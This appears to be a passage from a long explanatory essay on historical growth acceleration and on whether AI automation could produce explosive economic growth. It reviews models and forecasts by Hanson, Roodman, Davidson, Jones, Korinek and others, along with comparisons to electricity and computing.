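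It is even less clear when the new mode would arrive. World output grew nearly 500-fold in the hunting mode and about 200-fold in the farming mode, and by 2000 it had grown more in the industrial mode than in either of those. If modes end after a similar amount of growth, a new mode should have replaced industry in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got dates from 2067 to 2120 by counting in other ways.

He ran a check that more forecasters should copy, using only the data up to 1900 to see how much growth each version would have predicted for the following century. Actual growth was 37-fold. The version that added four curves together predicted 35-fold, and the CES version, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold.

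Growth since then has not matched the CES version either. That version dates the transition from farming to industry to 2020, when growth should be midway between the farming and industrial rates, or between 5% and 6% a year, but world output grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The projection of a two-week doubling time starts from an industrial economy that doubles every 6.3 years, and the world economy has never grown that fast.

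Hanson's account of why modes change is more useful than his numbers. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or until some technology gets cheap enough. Before it takes over, it should be visible as a small sector already growing at the rate the whole economy will later reach. He suggests science was one such sector, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. In 2000 he thought computer hardware, which doubled every year or two, might be the next. But he also says that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and nearly all slow down before they change it.

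### The doomsday equation

The third reading, continuous acceleration, began with population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* that dated the end of the world to Friday, 13 November 2026.

Their reasoning started from a difference between people and other animals. When animals multiply, they compete for food and their numbers level off. People can also talk to one another, copy inventions and work together, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive and grow faster. The three authors wrote this as an equation, fitted it to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and got

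population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the years remaining until late 2026 halve, so the formula gives an infinite population on the date itself. The paper said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

The date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. When von Foerster's article came out, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he didn't really believe the forecast. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von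 Foerster expected society to find a way to limit its population.

Still, the equation did well for longer than most forecasts do. It gives 4.7 billion people for 1987, when there were about 5 billion. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a follow-up, appeared in *Science* that year. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The error then grew quickly. The equation gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual population was 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when it was fewer than 8 billion.

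Roodman notes that the growth rate of world population had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968. People had begun to choose smaller families, which the equation didn't allow for. A total can stay close to a projected curve long after its growth rate has stopped following the trend, and world population did so for about 25 years after its growth rate began to fall.

### Kremer's isolated regions

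In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller economic explanation of the acceleration. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. This creates an ideas feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, these shared ideas raise output, and, in a world near subsistence, more output feeds more people, who have still more ideas.

Kremer compiled population estimates going back a million years and measured how strongly the population's growth rate depended on its size. By Roodman's account, he estimated *B*, the exponent in the equation for superexponential growth, at 1.22 (standard error 0.11) using data up to 1960, and at about 1.03 in another version. An exponent near 1 means the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population.

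Kremer also tested the feedback loop by comparing separate regions, which doesn't depend on the shape of one curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. Kremer assumed that the regions with more land started with more people. If the feedback loop is real, those regions should have developed more technology by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. Since better technology increased population in that period, they should also have been more densely populated.

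Population densities in 1500 ranked as expected from the theory. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out.

The gaps between the three largest regions are tenfold or more, so even bad population estimates would not change their order. This makes the comparison better evidence than most of the long time series. But size brings other advantages. A large landmass is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, for example, and five regions are too few to separate that from the effect of having more inventors. The test also doesn't show how fast growth accelerates, which a forecast needs.

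### Roodman's random histories

Von Foerster and Kremer both fitted smooth curves, which leave out random shocks such as plagues. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy will also slow growth for centuries afterwards. Roodman built a model in which such shocks happen at every moment and their effects carry forward. Its four parameters are the scale effect *B*, the rate of investment, the rate at which productive capacity wears out, and the amount of randomness.

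The case for expecting *B* to be positive comes from changing one assumption in ordinary growth theory. Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate. In Roodman's model, people invest part of their output in technology, as they do in factories and schools. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles every input. Twice the workers and machines would double output, and doubled technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. If the economy reinvests at the same rate, each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6, or 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Output in a model like this almost always explodes or decays instead of settling into steady growth.

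The model's estimate of *B*, fitted to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy has tended to raise its growth rate by a little under half. Roodman ran the model forward many times from 10,000 BCE with different random shocks. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it hadn't by 5000 CE. The median explosion year was 1527. When he started the runs from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes was 1 in 10^69.

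He had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible. The absurd confidence of that last figure comes from making no allowance for the equation being wrong.

Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output either. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that the instability could lead to explosive growth or to collapse. In one simulation he added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. Output began to explode as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero with them.

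Roodman also tested his model against the historical record. If the model were right, each new observation would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the forecast made from earlier data, and a high one would not make the next more likely to be high. He fitted the model to the years up to 1700 and compared its forecast for 1820 with the record. Actual output was at the 95th percentile, so the model had given only about a 5% chance to an economy that large. Roodman calls the model "surprised" by the industrial revolution. Output was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, even when the forecasts took the earlier growth into account. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

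Three high observations in a row followed by a run of low ones are hard to explain by chance. This pattern suggests that the 19th century was a break with the past, as in Hanson's reading, and that growth has levelled off since, which fits the steady reading.

### Working out the explosion date

A simplified version of the model shows where a date like 2047 comes from. It leaves out random shocks and capital depreciation, so it can't reproduce Roodman's result exactly.

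1. Start with a growth rate that depends on size, *g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*. Output then rises each year by the growth rate times output, so d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*).
2. Define a new quantity, *u* = *Y*^(−*B*). It gets smaller as output gets larger, and when *u* reaches zero, output is infinite.
3. By the chain rule, d*u*/d*t* = −*B* × *Y*^(−*B*−1) × d*Y*/d*t*. Putting in the expression from step 1, the powers of *Y* cancel and leave d*u*/d*t* = −*sB*. So *u* falls by the same amount every year.
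4. If output today is *Y*₀, then *u* starts at *Y*₀^(−*B*) and reaches zero after *Y*₀^(−*B*) / (*sB*) years. Since today's growth rate is *g* = *s* × *Y*₀^*B*, this equals 1/(*gB*).

The time left therefore depends only on today's growth rate and the scale effect, *B*. With growth of 3% a year and *B* of 0.55, it is 1/(0.03 × 0.55), or about 61 years, which is 2080 when counted from 2019. With the recent average growth rate of 3.7%, it is 49 years, which is 2068.

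Roodman's median of 2047 is only 28 years after 2019. For the formula to give 28 years, growth in 2019 would have to be 1/(28 × 0.55), or about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. The shocks and the wearing out of capital may explain some of the gap, but the most likely explanation, as his own check suggests, is that the curve that fits ten thousand years of history runs well above recent growth. The 2047 forecast therefore depends on the economy soon returning to a trend it has been falling behind for decades.

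The formula also implies that if growth stays at 3%, the explosion is always 61 years away, so the predicted date moves back a year every year. The estimated date has moved back almost that fast. With data through 2000, Roodman's preferred series gives a median explosion date of 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delays it by sixteen years, to 2047. De Long's series, also stopped at 2000, gives a date of 2022.

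Other choices also change the projected date of the explosion. Roodman got dates between 2041 and 2060 depending on whether he included the million years before farming and whether he used yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950. His model gave 2175 when he applied it to population alone. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, fits a similar curve, with a scale effect between about 0.5 and 0.75. Extrapolating from growth between the years 0 and 500 gives an explosion somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gives about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gives the later 20th century.

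### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and its governance, found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had mostly ignored, including series based on radiocarbon dating. These series often show isolated bursts of growth, and the better-founded ones fit steady acceleration slightly poorly. He concluded that a single jump in the growth rate around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as steady acceleration does.

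A small error in the population estimates could make the early acceleration disappear. McEvedy and Jones put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, it doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth sped up. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, which is 50% more, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth would have slowed down. In one historical population database that climate modellers use, the database's own estimate for that year has a margin of error of 75% either way.

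Roodman tested whether bad early data could distort his forecast. He lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, then raised them all, and the explosion date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, while Garfinkel worries that some are too high and others too low, which can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

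Replying under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought this removed only one of several pieces of evidence for acceleration. Growth also sped up over the much longer span from prehistory to the present. It kept speeding up for several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and Christiano thought that a few separate exponentials fit those centuries very badly. Hanson needed his unexplained fourth curve for this same period. Christiano also objected that a model with more parameters should be expected to fit better, and that people see separate revolutions in the record largely because historians have always told the story that way.

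Roodman replied that Garfinkel had rejected only the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to size. That claim means *B* equals 1, the value von Foerster and Kremer found for population. But growth speeds up without limit for any *B* greater than 0, though a smaller value delays the explosion. With growth at 3%, the formula puts the explosion 33 years away for a *B* of 1 and 61 years away for a *B* of 0.55.

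Roodman is right about the mathematics, but a positive *B* doesn't rule out Garfinkel's alternative. Suppose growth had been slow and constant until 1750, jumped once, and been fast and constant ever since. The economy would still have been small when growth was slow and large when it was fast, so the estimate of *B* would be positive. We can tell the two histories apart by checking where the smooth curve misses the data. If growth jumped once, the curve should be too low soon after the jump and too high later. Roodman found this pattern in his own results, and in the same reply he allowed that accelerations may be best seen as separate episodes.

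He added that episodic growth is no reason for complacency, since Hanson's model consists entirely of episodes and still ends with an economy that doubles in weeks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the organisation where Roodman did this work, makes the same point in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog, Cold Takes. He says that if history turned out to be a series of growth modes, he would still think explosive growth this century quite possible, though his case would be somewhat weaker. He also grants that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern in timing or speed.

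## Whether AI would speed up growth again

Past acceleration is a reason to expect more only if its cause still operates or could start again. The leading explanation is Michael Kremer's ideas feedback loop, in which a growing population has more ideas, which allow it to grow faster. In rich countries the loop stopped working when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. The argument for a new acceleration is that machines could take the place of the extra people.

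### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) works out this argument for Open Philanthropy, where Roodman had made his projection. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. World population growth kept rising until 1968, but he focuses on the countries that had the most advanced technology.

Before the break, labour, capital and technology all increased when output did. Afterwards only capital and technology did, and those two weren't enough to keep growth accelerating. The number of researchers kept growing exponentially, but each 1% improvement in technology took more research than the last. These two trends roughly cancelled out, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

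This account explains both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth that followed, while Roodman's curve explains only the acceleration. But economists built this account knowing both facts, so its fit isn't much of a test. If growth jumped once around the industrial revolution, as Garfinkel suspects, the loop also has less acceleration to explain.

The same theory implies that without AI, economic growth should fade, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows. But if AI systems can replace people in production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth should accelerate again. Davidson concludes that both stagnation and growth above 30% a year are plausible this century.

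The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones replied that this ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If it was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and by the same logic we should consider growth of 300%. He thought history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. He also thought people underestimate what 30% growth means. Incomes would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, while American income per person is now, by his estimate, only about 100 times the level at which people starve.

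Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have said the same about 3% growth, and would have been wrong. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses 30% growth because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect 30% growth. To judge whether such growth is likely, we need to look at how the loop would work.

### What changes when machines replace workers

A simple production function shows why growth settles down in one case and accelerates in the other:

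*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

*Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. The exponents mean that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.7%. Research improves technology, but with diminishing returns. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate from American data which implies that a lasting 1% increase in research eventually raises technology by about 0.32%.

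Suppose output goes up by 1% for some reason, and people keep investing the same shares of it in capital and research.

1. Capital eventually grows by 1%, which adds 0.3% to output.
2. Research grows by 1%, which eventually adds 0.32%.
3. The number of workers stays the same and adds nothing, so the original 1% has produced another 0.62%.
4. That 0.62% produces another 0.38%, then 0.24%, and so on. The total gain approaches 2.6% and stops there.

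In this economy, growth continues only if something outside the loop keeps adding to it, such as a growing workforce.

Now suppose machines can do every job, so money can buy labour. With 1% more output, the economy can afford 1% more machine workers, which adds another 0.7% to output. The first 1% increase now produces a further increase of 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.32%. That produces another of 1.74%, then 2.3%, and growth keeps speeding up.

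Growth accelerates as long as the three numbers add up to more than 1. It would do so even if output also depended on a fixed input, such as land, provided that input's exponent was below 0.32. The same arithmetic applies to farming societies, where extra output fed extra workers.

Growth could also be very fast without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which technology never improves but people can buy AI workers. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, and each system did the job of an average American worker, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year as long as people invested at least a fifth of output. Western countries have often saved about that much. However, the $15,000 covers only computing, and AI systems that did physical work such as plumbing would also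 need robotic hands.

So it is easy to get explosive growth out of standard economic models. Whether the real economy would behave this way depends on three premises:

- AI can replace people in nearly all work.
- No bottleneck holds back the rest of the economy.
- Ideas don't get harder to find so quickly that extra research stops paying for itself.

### Work that machines can't do

Benjamin Jones's main doubt about whether AI would speed up growth again is that bottlenecks could hold it back. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Yet farming, which once made up about half of the economy, now makes up a couple of per cent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew by more than 30% a year for decades, while American productivity growth did not speed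 up and may have slowed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As an economy gets better at producing something, that thing becomes a smaller share of the economy, and growth depends more on the sectors where productivity is still low.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones present a model in which an economy can automate nearly all its tasks and still grow at a steady rate.

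The key parameter in such models is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. If it is 0.5 and machines make half of all tasks free and unlimited, the workers who did those tasks move to the other half, which then has twice as many people per task. Output rises to 1 / (0.5 / 2), or four times what it was, and can't go higher until machines take over more tasks or people get better at the rest. At this elasticity, the ceiling is 1 / (share of tasks still done by people)² times the original output.

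| Share of tasks automated | Highest possible output (start = 1) | Average growth if the economy gets there in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 100 | 26% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 58% |
| 100% | no ceiling | – |

A lower elasticity lowers the ceilings. At 0.25, automating 90% of tasks would allow output to grow 22-fold instead of 100-fold.

Growth can be very fast for a couple of decades despite bottlenecks, if machines take over most work in that time. Jones thought that even a few bottlenecks would severely limit growth, which is true if they cover a large share of spending or if automation takes a century. He also pointed out that replacing a worker doesn't always increase output. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but they wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and adding more of them might slow everyone down.

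Davidson replied that output could grow a great deal before this mattered. Some people already consume goods and services worth more than $1 million a year, about 100 times the world average. If AI let everyone live like that within 18 years, the economy would have grown by about 30% a year without needing anything as strange as a one-minute trip across America. This assumes that AI could supply everyone with what rich people buy, including well-located land and other people's time.

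Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how bottlenecks have worked so far. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers, and that most growth came from moving more tasks to machines. They estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks industries had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

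They then ran their model forward. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but income becomes infinite only once machines have taken over the last human task.

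Both runs use the same equations, and their results differ because they assume AI will resemble different industries. Using a detailed causal model still leaves a reference class problem, but narrows it to a more specific question. This is some progress, since researchers can check over the next few years whether law firms and hospitals are automating as quickly as chipmakers did.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They complain that many of these objections come without numbers. For example, physical limits must stop growth eventually, but without numbers we can't know whether that would happen at twice today's output or a million times. They take regulation more seriously, though they think governments would have to coordinate worldwide and for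 a long time to hold growth back. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn against putting much confidence in that figure.

Economists designed these models for economies growing at a few per cent a year, which is one reason for caution. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu's opponent argued that a model's simplifications are more likely to matter the further it gets from what it was meant to explain. Besiroglu answered that growth had sped up by about as much before, with farming and with industry, and that countries have often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries were catching up, and could copy technologies that already existed elsewhere. Their record shows that people can build factories and train workers that quickly, but not that they can invent things at the same pace.

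### When AI does AI research

In the economy as a whole, the returns to extra research are only about a third of what the feedback loop would need to sustain itself, so replacing workers with AI has to make up the rest. The loop could be stronger within AI research, because better software lets the same computers do more research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the equation behind several recent models, including one that Davidson, Anton Korinek and two colleagues published in 2026. Let *C* be the amount of computing power and *A* the efficiency of the software. Their product is the amount of research that AI systems can do. Then

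growth rate of *A* = constant × (*C* × *A*)^λ / *A*^φ

Here λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. φ measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If computing power stays fixed, progress in AI software accelerates when λ/φ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. For American productivity in general, λ/φ is 0.32, the figure used in the earlier arithmetic.

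When λ is greater than φ, the equation implies infinite efficiency by a certain date. Ord thinks this is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. Each improvement involves designing a system, building it and putting it to work on the next one, and the time this takes is the generation time. If a generation can never take less than three months, for example, there are at most four a year, so progress by any given date would be finite, even if each generation brought an enormous improvement. Efficiency can become infinite by a certain date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, as in Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity, which the usual equation doesn't allow.

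The practical question is how long an acceleration could last, since nobody in this field expects infinite efficiency. Ord expects it to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further. Benjamin Jones had made a similar point about science in general. If an AI needs a larger particle collider to test its theory, it must wait for someone to build one.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to counting research as a single quantity. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. If only efficiency improves,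 the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks, with less computing for each.

Each kind of progress needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what that kind of progress contributes. Tadepalli estimated the return on capability from measurements by the evaluation group METR. The length of software and research tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled every four to seven months. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. His estimate is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated return on efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the inputs, AI progress became self-sustaining 49% of the time.

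That 49% shouldn't be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model covers the computing that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing they need for experiments and for training new systems, which could hold them back. The model is more useful for showing what to measure. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress became self-sustaining, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

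AI companies report that AI has sped up their own research. But each publishes different statistics, and Tadepalli says it is unclear whether these are the most important ones for forecasting.

Knowing exactly what share of research tasks AI can do isn't enough to tell how much faster research would go. Suppose AI could do a quarter of the tasks in unlimited quantities and researchers moved to the rest. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, total research could rise by a factor of about 2.1 at most. How close it came to that limit would depend on how much research each unit of computing produced, which is the efficiency side of the loop.

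### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Growth could rise quickly before any of these loops starts, just because AI takes over a lot of existing work in a few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this effect might be in the United States. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. The paper compares three scenarios with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year.

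| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
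| Growth of GDP per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

At its core, the model multiplies four numbers to estimate the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Wages make up about 60% of the economy. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all work, people use it for 60% of that half, and the gain is 0.8 in logarithms (a factor of 2.2). TFP therefore rises by about 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14%. The exact model gives 13%. GDP rises by much more, mainly because investors build more capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not pay for this much capital, but argue that investors around the world finance computing capacity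 and that it takes only a year or two to build.

Other economists have used the same formula and got very different answers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two results from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7. The formula is simple, so nearly all the disagreement is about its inputs.

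The hardest inputs to judge in the scenarios are how much work AI can affect and how much people will use it. By the paper's estimates, AI could affect 14% of work in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all work. This share would have to triple by 2030 in the modest scenario and grow about twentyfold in the extreme one. Korinek told NPR that AI will have no economic effect if nobody uses it, however capable it is (NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026)). Past technologies spread slowly, which counts against the extreme scenario.

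The 15% growth in that scenario comes from moving office work to machines over a few years, and almost none of it comes from the ideas feedback loop. By 2030, AI has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because research still needs physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. The model also doesn't let research improve AI itself, so the paper calls its figure for innovation a likely lower bound. Office and professional jobs make up 62% of employment and the model leaves out robots, so growth would have to slow after the shift unless robots or faster research took over.

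The results also depend on the elasticity of substitution, which the model sets at 0.5. At that value, the work that AI doesn't touch becomes a bottleneck, and wages there end up 34% higher than without AI in the extreme scenario. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and above 1 the bottleneck disappears.

The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they don't show which future is more likely. They nearly coincide until 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, though other economic shocks might make it harder to tell.

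Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that such studies deal only with how much the economy can produce and rarely with what people would want the extra output for. Her objection has some force for the extreme scenario, in which nearly 18% of office and professional workers are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses.

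### Five conditions and a bet

The economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that textbook models can turn this into explosive growth. They still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They say that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

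1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that machines produce, and not mainly on personal services, messy jobs or scarce physical goods.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first two conditions, that AI replaces workers and avoids bottlenecks, are also premises the growth models need. The condition about buyers is Coyle's point. The one about research seems too strict. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any contribution from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's economy of AI workers grows by 30% with no new technology. Automation alone could produce double-digit growth for a few years, but sustaining it for decades would require explosive progress in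 research.

It would also be a mistake to guess a probability for each condition and multiply them, because the conditions aren't independent. Firms that expect strong demand will automate faster, and fast automation of research would make the rest of the economy easier to automate. Multiplying would therefore understate the chance that all the conditions hold. For five conditions with a 60% chance each, it gives only 8%.

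Moll and Imas also suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a good way to see what a forecast implies, but it has the same limit as Benjamin Jones's point about 30% growth, because people judge what is plausible by a lifetime of 2% growth.

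Moll, but not Imas, has bet money against explosive AI-driven growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which were agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho, who is also betting against fast growth.

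At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. Taking the bet suggests that Moll thinks the chance is below 20% and MacAskill thinks it is higher, but it doesn't show how far from 20% either estimate is. Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill to win. Its 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary increase of about 16.6%, and subtracting population growth would lower that by only a fraction of a percentage point.

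The bet is an easier test for Moll than the claim in his article, which concerns growth above 10% and a period of up to 15 years. If American income per person grew by 12% a year from 2030, he would win the bet even though the article called such growth extremely unlikely.

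## AI compared with steam, electricity and computers

All of these growth models depend heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI, and economists can't get that figure from the equations. Many estimate it from the history of steam power, electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies. Under the usual definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, a general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and leads people to invent other things that depend on it. Electricity, for example, reached nearly every factory and home, became much cheaper, and made the washing machine and the radio possible.

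People who put AI in this class usually expect it to change the economy a great deal, but over decades.

### Whether AI fits the definition

AI has spread to most occupations, but usually only a minority of workers in each use it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports a survey of American workers on their use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In more than 80% of occupations, and on more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use it. At least half do so in only 40% of occupations and on less than 3% of tasks.

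AI has kept improving. The computing power behind large language models has doubled every nine or ten months since 2016, according to research cited in *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024), and the price of computing has fallen by about 22% a year.

The evidence that AI leads to further inventions is newer. Aghion and Bunel mention AlphaFold, which helps researchers find new proteins, and GNoME, which suggests new materials, though someone still has to make and test each material. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity until everyone had one, and then its effect on growth faded. The dynamo kept leading to new products and ways of working, and the microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues call AI's effect on innovation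 "a crucial open question".

AI fits the definition of a general-purpose technology reasonably well, but forecasters can't infer from that how large its effects will be. Economists choose the members of this class in hindsight. Nuclear power looked like a candidate in the 1950s, but economists don't count it because it never spread far beyond power stations, ships and hospitals. Forecasters can therefore use the history of the class to study how successful technologies spread, but not to estimate how likely a new one is to succeed.

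### Why the gains came late

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David responded in 1990 with the history of the electric motor.

In older factories, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Owners had to place the machines along the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Many first used one large electric motor to turn the same shaft, which changed little. From the 1910s they gave each machine its own small motor, removed the shaft, and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

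Owners were also reluctant to scrap factories that still worked. David estimates that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The productivity gains came nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

Aghion and Bunel compare the growth of output per hour of work before, during and after the main waves of electricity and computing:

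| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% a year (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) |
| Computing, United States | 1.4% a year (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) |

In both cases, growth fell back below its earlier rate, so forecasters who use these cases expect AI to provide a temporary boost.

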